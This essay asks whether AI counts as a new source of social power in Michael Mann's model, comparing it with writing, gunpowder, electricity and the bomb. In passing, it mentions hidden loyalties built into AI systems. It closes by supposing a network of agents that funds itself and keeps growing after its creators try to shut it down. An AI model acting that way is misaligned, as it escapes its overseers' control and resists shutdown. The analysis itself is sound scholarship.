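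A government's opponents would have AI as well. Open-weight models can help dissidents organise, hide their messages and find weaknesses in government systems. This would help most if both sides had similar models and enough compute to run them. A government that could run a million agents against an opposition with a few thousand would still have a large advantage.

Finally, the ruler might only replace some of his dependence on soldiers with dependence on the engineers who train and maintain the AI. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army, and they might be easier to bribe or frighten. They would also know how to build hidden loyalties into the systems.

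Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend independent checks for hidden loyalties, shared access to powerful systems among several parts of government, and AI that refuses to help with a coup. The last proposal is in tension with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon wanted a tool that would not refuse lawful orders in the middle of an operation. A model that refuses only unlawful orders would suit both sides in principle, but it would have to distinguish lawful from unlawful orders quickly, using whatever information its operators chose to give it.

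## Do the differences make AI a new source of power?

The argument from precedent is that nuclear weapons changed world politics very suddenly, yet Mann needed only military and political power to describe them. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that mattered for that classification, it does not need to be classified as a new source of power either.

However, AI lacks most of the features that put the bomb under those two headings. The bomb gives its owner the means to commit lethal violence, armed forces keep it, and a head of government decides whether to use it. People mostly use AI for tasks such as writing software and reports. Private companies own the leading models, and almost anyone can rent one.

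The nuclear precedent rules out adding AI to the list of sources of power merely because its effects will be very large, but there may be a better argument for adding it.

One of the reasons for Mann's decision also applies to AI. In 2006 Mann agreed with Collins that Mann's sources of power are "embodied in real networks of people". The people who organised around the bomb did so within existing armies and states. It therefore matters whether people are organising around AI in some way other than as another company, army, government or movement. The bomb alone is weak evidence on this question, so older technologies are worth examining too.

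### Writing, gunpowder and electricity

Writing is the older technology closest to AI in breadth. Mann classed it as a technique because officials, merchants and priests could all use it for their own purposes. For long periods very few people could write, but this did not make them a separate power. In early medieval Europe, kings relied heavily on the clergy for literate officials, which gave the Church influence inside many governments. Even so, the Church's power was ideological in Mann's scheme, and writing was one of its tools.

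Gunpowder is the closest comparison to the bomb. In *Michael Mannin maailmanhistoria ja vallan muodot*, a Finnish survey of Mann's four volumes, Heiskala (2015) explains that Mann traces the growth of the European state to centuries of military innovation and constant war. War brought heavier taxes and conscription, and people who had tried to avoid the state began to fight for control of it. Mann's categories cover all of this, because armies exercised military power when they killed with guns, and royal officials exercised political power when they collected taxes.

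Weapons also only partly explain Spain's conquest of the Inca. About 100 Spanish infantrymen and 60 horsemen brought better arms, as well as ships, skill in navigation and better military organisation. Heiskala adds European diseases, which Mann leaves out.

Electricity belongs mainly to economic power. It spread during the second industrial revolution, which Mann emphasises in his third volume. Schroeder explains in *The IEMP model and its critics* that Mann links industrialism more to a rise in collective power than to a change in distributive power. People could produce far more together, but industry did not fundamentally change who had power over whom, and nation-states adapted it to their own ends. This account may understate the power of electricity companies, many of which were local monopolies. However, a company that overcharges its customers is using a familiar economic power,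 and a government that caps its prices is using political power.

All three technologies were classified under existing sources of power, as the bomb was. Since Mann's definition excludes every device, the cases are more useful as a record of what happened. Existing organisations took over each technology, and some grew much stronger while others declined. AI will probably follow the same pattern unless something about it prevents existing organisations from absorbing it.

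### What each difference does to the argument

AI's wide range of uses makes it look more like writing than like a new source of power. If soldiers, shopkeepers and preachers all use the same models, they are using a technique that serves all four existing sources. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* supports this reading, at least in its title, and observes that debates about AI tend to focus on whether the models are intelligent, autonomous agents.

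Even people who expect AI to do great harm can describe that harm without adding a new source of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes three "societal systems", the economy, culture and states, which are close to Mann's sources without the military. It traces how power in one system affects the others. For example, rich companies can buy media outlets and lobby politicians, and companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites. On this account, AI can do harm through existing institutions.

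A technique can still help some sources of power more than others. The alphabet helped traders to rival empires, and AI might shift the balance of power as much. Such a shift would not require adding a new source to Mann's list.

AI also seems less like a new source of power if nearly everyone has it. Once nearly everyone can read, literacy no longer gives a particular group power over the rest, and open-weight models could spread AI widely enough to have a similar effect. But far fewer people have the best models and the compute to run them at scale. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

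*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists resources a country could use to get ahead or hold a rival back, including AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A small group that controls these has an advantage over everyone else, but it gets that advantage by buying, building and regulating, which are economic and political activities. Clancy and Naugle call AI an instrument of national power.

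Mann sees private ownership, which looks like the biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons, as an ordinary feature of capitalism. If AI companies can refuse a government's terms, economic power has grown somewhat relative to political power, but Mann's list of sources of power already includes both.

The government may not lose much power if private companies own AI. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) recounts an argument by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman about the internet. The United States preferred to privatise it rather than regulate it jointly with other countries, and American dominance over the flow of information then gave the government an exceptional ability to watch other states. AI companies could turn out to be equally useful to the government, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that they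 may bargain harder.

### Broad use and few developers

None of the three differences justifies a new entry by itself, but the combination of breadth and concentration might. Writing had many uses, but nobody could control its supply for long. Nuclear weapons had few owners but also few uses. An electricity company could cut off customers or raise the price, but it could not control what they wrote by electric light.

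An AI developer can influence what its models write by training them to refuse some requests and to treat a disputed question in a particular way. If many people rely on a model, one decision by its developer can affect soldiers, bank clerks, civil servants and schoolchildren in dozens of countries at once.

The medieval clergy are a partial precedent for AI developers. They were a small group with a skill that every government needed, and they belonged to a Church that crossed borders. But the Church had a much firmer hold on its members and followers than any AI developer has on its customers, who can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did within hours. If one company's models pulled far ahead of the rest, its position would be much stronger and might have no good precedent.

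Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, used the term "structural power" for the capacity to shape the framework within which others have to act, as opposed to the power to win a particular dispute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies the idea to AI, locating structural power in the control of finance, supply chains, technical standards and cloud platforms, as well as in the ownership of models and data.

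Strange's list, a rival to Mann's, also has four entries: security, production, finance and knowledge. AI would affect all of them, and companies that develop it would probably draw most of their power from production and knowledge. So her list does not obviously need a fifth entry either.

Structural power describes an AI developer's influence well, because the developer can shape what a schoolchild reads without giving the child orders. Mann would probably call much of this diffused power. But "structural power" describes how the influence works, and the developer still needs money, chips and customers to keep it. In Mann's scheme, the influence is therefore mostly economic power, with an ideological side if people come to trust the company's models on questions of value.

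A broader network could grow up around AI, as one did around nuclear weapons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the success of the Manhattan Project encouraged governments and businesses to spend heavily on science with military potential. This spending helped form the military-industrial complex, and the paper describes similar pressures behind AI spending in the United States and China. The military-industrial complex was very powerful, but its members were arms companies, officers and officials. Even Thompson, who thought it was driving the world towards extermination, did not claim it was a new basis of society. An AI version would probably be another mixture of economic, military and political power.

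### Is Mann's list at fault?

Some sociologists thought Mann's list was incomplete long before the current debate about AI. Jack Goldstone, who studies revolutions and economic growth, complained in 2006 that Mann had left scientific knowledge out of his explanation of the rise of the West. Schroeder repeats the complaint in *Global Powers*.

Schroeder's version starts from the premise, which Mann accepts, that the two industrial revolutions enormously increased collective power. Science and technology must explain a good part of that increase. But if they are not a source of power in Mann's theory, they enter it from outside, as "extra-social forces" in Schroeder's phrase. The theory then leaves one of the largest increases in human power partly unexplained.

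Schroeder (2007), in *Rethinking Science, Technology, and Social Change*, defends technological determinism, roughly the view that technology drives social change instead of merely reflecting it. He admits that Mann has another explanation, in which war strengthened states, states promoted economic growth, and growth strengthened the states further. He thinks this may be close to the truth but finds it unsatisfying as a theory. His own list consists of market capitalism, the state and science.

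According to Heiskala, Mann concedes that he should have paid more attention to science, especially in the second industrial revolution. But he still maintains that scientists serve people who hold other kinds of power.

AI makes this reply less convincing. The physicists who built the bomb worked for the army, whereas some AI researchers have founded companies worth many billions of dollars and negotiate with the Pentagon over how it may use their work. But they can negotiate because they run companies. A university laboratory that made the same discoveries and gave them away would have prestige but little control. So although Mann was too quick to treat scientists as servants, his categories still cover those who come to own companies.

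Heiskala wants to add two sources to Mann's four. *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (Heiskala, 2016) calls the result the NACEMP model, after natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political power. *For a Holistic Social Science* (Heiskala, 2018), presented at a conference, replaces "military" with "violence-related" in a later version of the model.

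Natural power comes from the human body and the environment. River valleys, for instance, gave early farmers an advantage by letting them irrigate their fields. Crops and farming methods also spread more easily across Eurasia than through Africa or the Americas, because much of Eurasia lies at similar latitudes.

Artefactual power covers science as an institution, along with tools, technologies and every kind of infrastructure. Heiskala thinks this restores something Mann lost after his first volume, which attracted readers partly because it showed how ploughs, ships and the distance an army could march shaped history. Mann wrote much less about such things in the later volumes.

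One objection to artefactual power is that artefacts increase what people can do together but do not give anyone power over anyone else. Heiskala replies that motorways and the internet give large advantages to people with cars and computers and marginalise everyone else. He also mentions the Berlin Wall, which had power over the people it stopped.

Motorways are a better example than the wall. East Germany built the wall and posted armed guards along it, so Mann could attribute its effect to political and military power. But nobody orders people without cars to stay at home. Their disadvantage comes from thousands of separate decisions about where to put roads, shops and houses.

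The other objection is that a source of power needs a group of people to organise and use it. Heiskala replies that artefacts have many effects that nobody intended, especially in combination, so they have some power independent of their users. This is true, but markets and wars have unintended effects too. If such effects were enough to make something a source of power, it is hard to see what would limit the list of sources.

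Mann and Heiskala disagree largely because they define a source of power differently. Mann means a way of organising people, while Heiskala means anything that gives people capacities or limits them, including a river. Heiskala's definition is useful for the environmental crisis, one of his main examples, because the climate matters whether or not anyone has organised it. He offers his longer list of sources as an extra tool for such cases and is happy for other researchers to keep using Mann's.

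Adopting Heiskala's list would not make AI a new source of power. Artefactual power is defined to include all technologies, so the source would be as old as the first stone tools. Since the category covers both AI and the bomb, it does not support the argument that AI deserves an entry because it differs from the bomb.

The category does raise the good question of whether some artefacts require a particular kind of organisation. Brey (2005) cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed that nuclear power plants need centralised, hierarchical management to run safely, while solar energy does not. Nuclear weapons seem to need a strict chain of command even more than power plants do. AI is mixed, since only a large organisation can train a leading model but one person can run a small one.

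Mann responds to the proposal in *Response to the critics*, his closing chapter of *Global Powers*, the 2016 book that contains Heiskala's essay. He discusses artefactual power there but still works with four sources, which he calls "irreducible one to another". A technology does not easily meet that standard, because its effects depend heavily on whether an army, a company or a government is using it.

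### AI agents as members of organisations

Heiskala's category and the comparison with writing both class AI as a thing, which is harder to accept for AI agents. A bomb's owner needs an organisation to guard it and draw up a target list, whereas agents can do part of an organisation's work themselves, such as reading reports, drafting instructions and checking what other agents have done. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a collection of highly capable agents "rivals a skilled workforce", which in effect turns capital into labour.

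If a company with ten employees and ten thousand AI agents earned as much as a competitor with several thousand employees, its owners would have the same sort of economic power as the competitor's. The big change would be for workers. They can strike for better terms today, but a strike would achieve very little if companies could replace most of them with agents.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a military equivalent, in which a dictator builds an army and police force of drones and robots designed to obey completely. A cyberattack on such a force could give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks on an army only weaken it. Somebody outside government might also build an automated army from scratch. This would be a frightening change in who can have military power, but the army would still work by killing people or threatening to.

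In both examples, a person is still in charge. Yasseri (2025), in *The Human in the Machine*, observes that AI systems increasingly take part in decisions and institutional processes that only humans used to govern. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, conclude that some of these systems have become a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. In their view, the printing press and electricity mainly amplified the power of existing actors, while advanced AI systems exercise power themselves when they screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. They describe what the systems do, without claiming that the systems are conscious or are persons.

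Like Mann, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues divide power into a few basic kinds. Their five "power modalities" are economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. All four of their actors use the same five, so they have added a new holder of power but no new kind of power. Similarly, trade unions were new holders of power in the nineteenth century, and Mann can describe them without treating union power as a separate source.

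A loan system is also probably not an actor in its own right. The bank chooses the system, decides how much risk to accept and can switch it off. Banks used scoring formulas to approve loans long before modern AI, and few people thought of the formulas as members of society. The case for calling AI an actor would be stronger for agents that set their own targets and are hard to replace.

A better argument for a new source starts from Mann's treatment of the state. He counts political power as a source because of how the state is organised, even though the state has no technique of its own. If AI agents made possible a form of organisation as distinctive as the state, the same reasoning might justify counting that form as a new source.

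Such a form is at least imaginable. Every human organisation has to persuade, pay or force people with their own interests to work together, and much of Mann's work describes how they do it. Ten thousand copies of one model might cooperate without wages, shared beliefs or fear of punishment. They could pass on everything they learned to new copies, and the organisation could double in size as soon as it had the chips. If companies and governments had to become something similar to compete, Mann's list would look out of date.

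One objection is that copies of a model may not cooperate so smoothly, since they can have different instructions and information. Another is that the organisation would still have to pay, persuade, threaten or make rules for people outside it, and these are the four existing sources of power. But the second objection does not settle the matter, because the state also borrows its techniques from the other sources, and Mann still listed it as a separate source.

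It is unclear how independent the organisation would have to be, because Mann has changed his wording. In 2006 he wrote that his four networks have some causal autonomy, but that this does not amount to "logics of development". Ten years later he wrote that each source has a distinct logic of development. A network of agents would meet the earlier standard more easily.

Today's agents don't meet either standard. Companies and government departments use them without becoming a new kind of organization. Somebody else pays for the chips the agents run on, and developers decide when to replace the agents. Competition between AI companies explains most of how agents have changed since 2023. A more serious candidate would be a network of agents that earned its own money, rented its own computers and kept growing after the people who set it up tried to shut it down.
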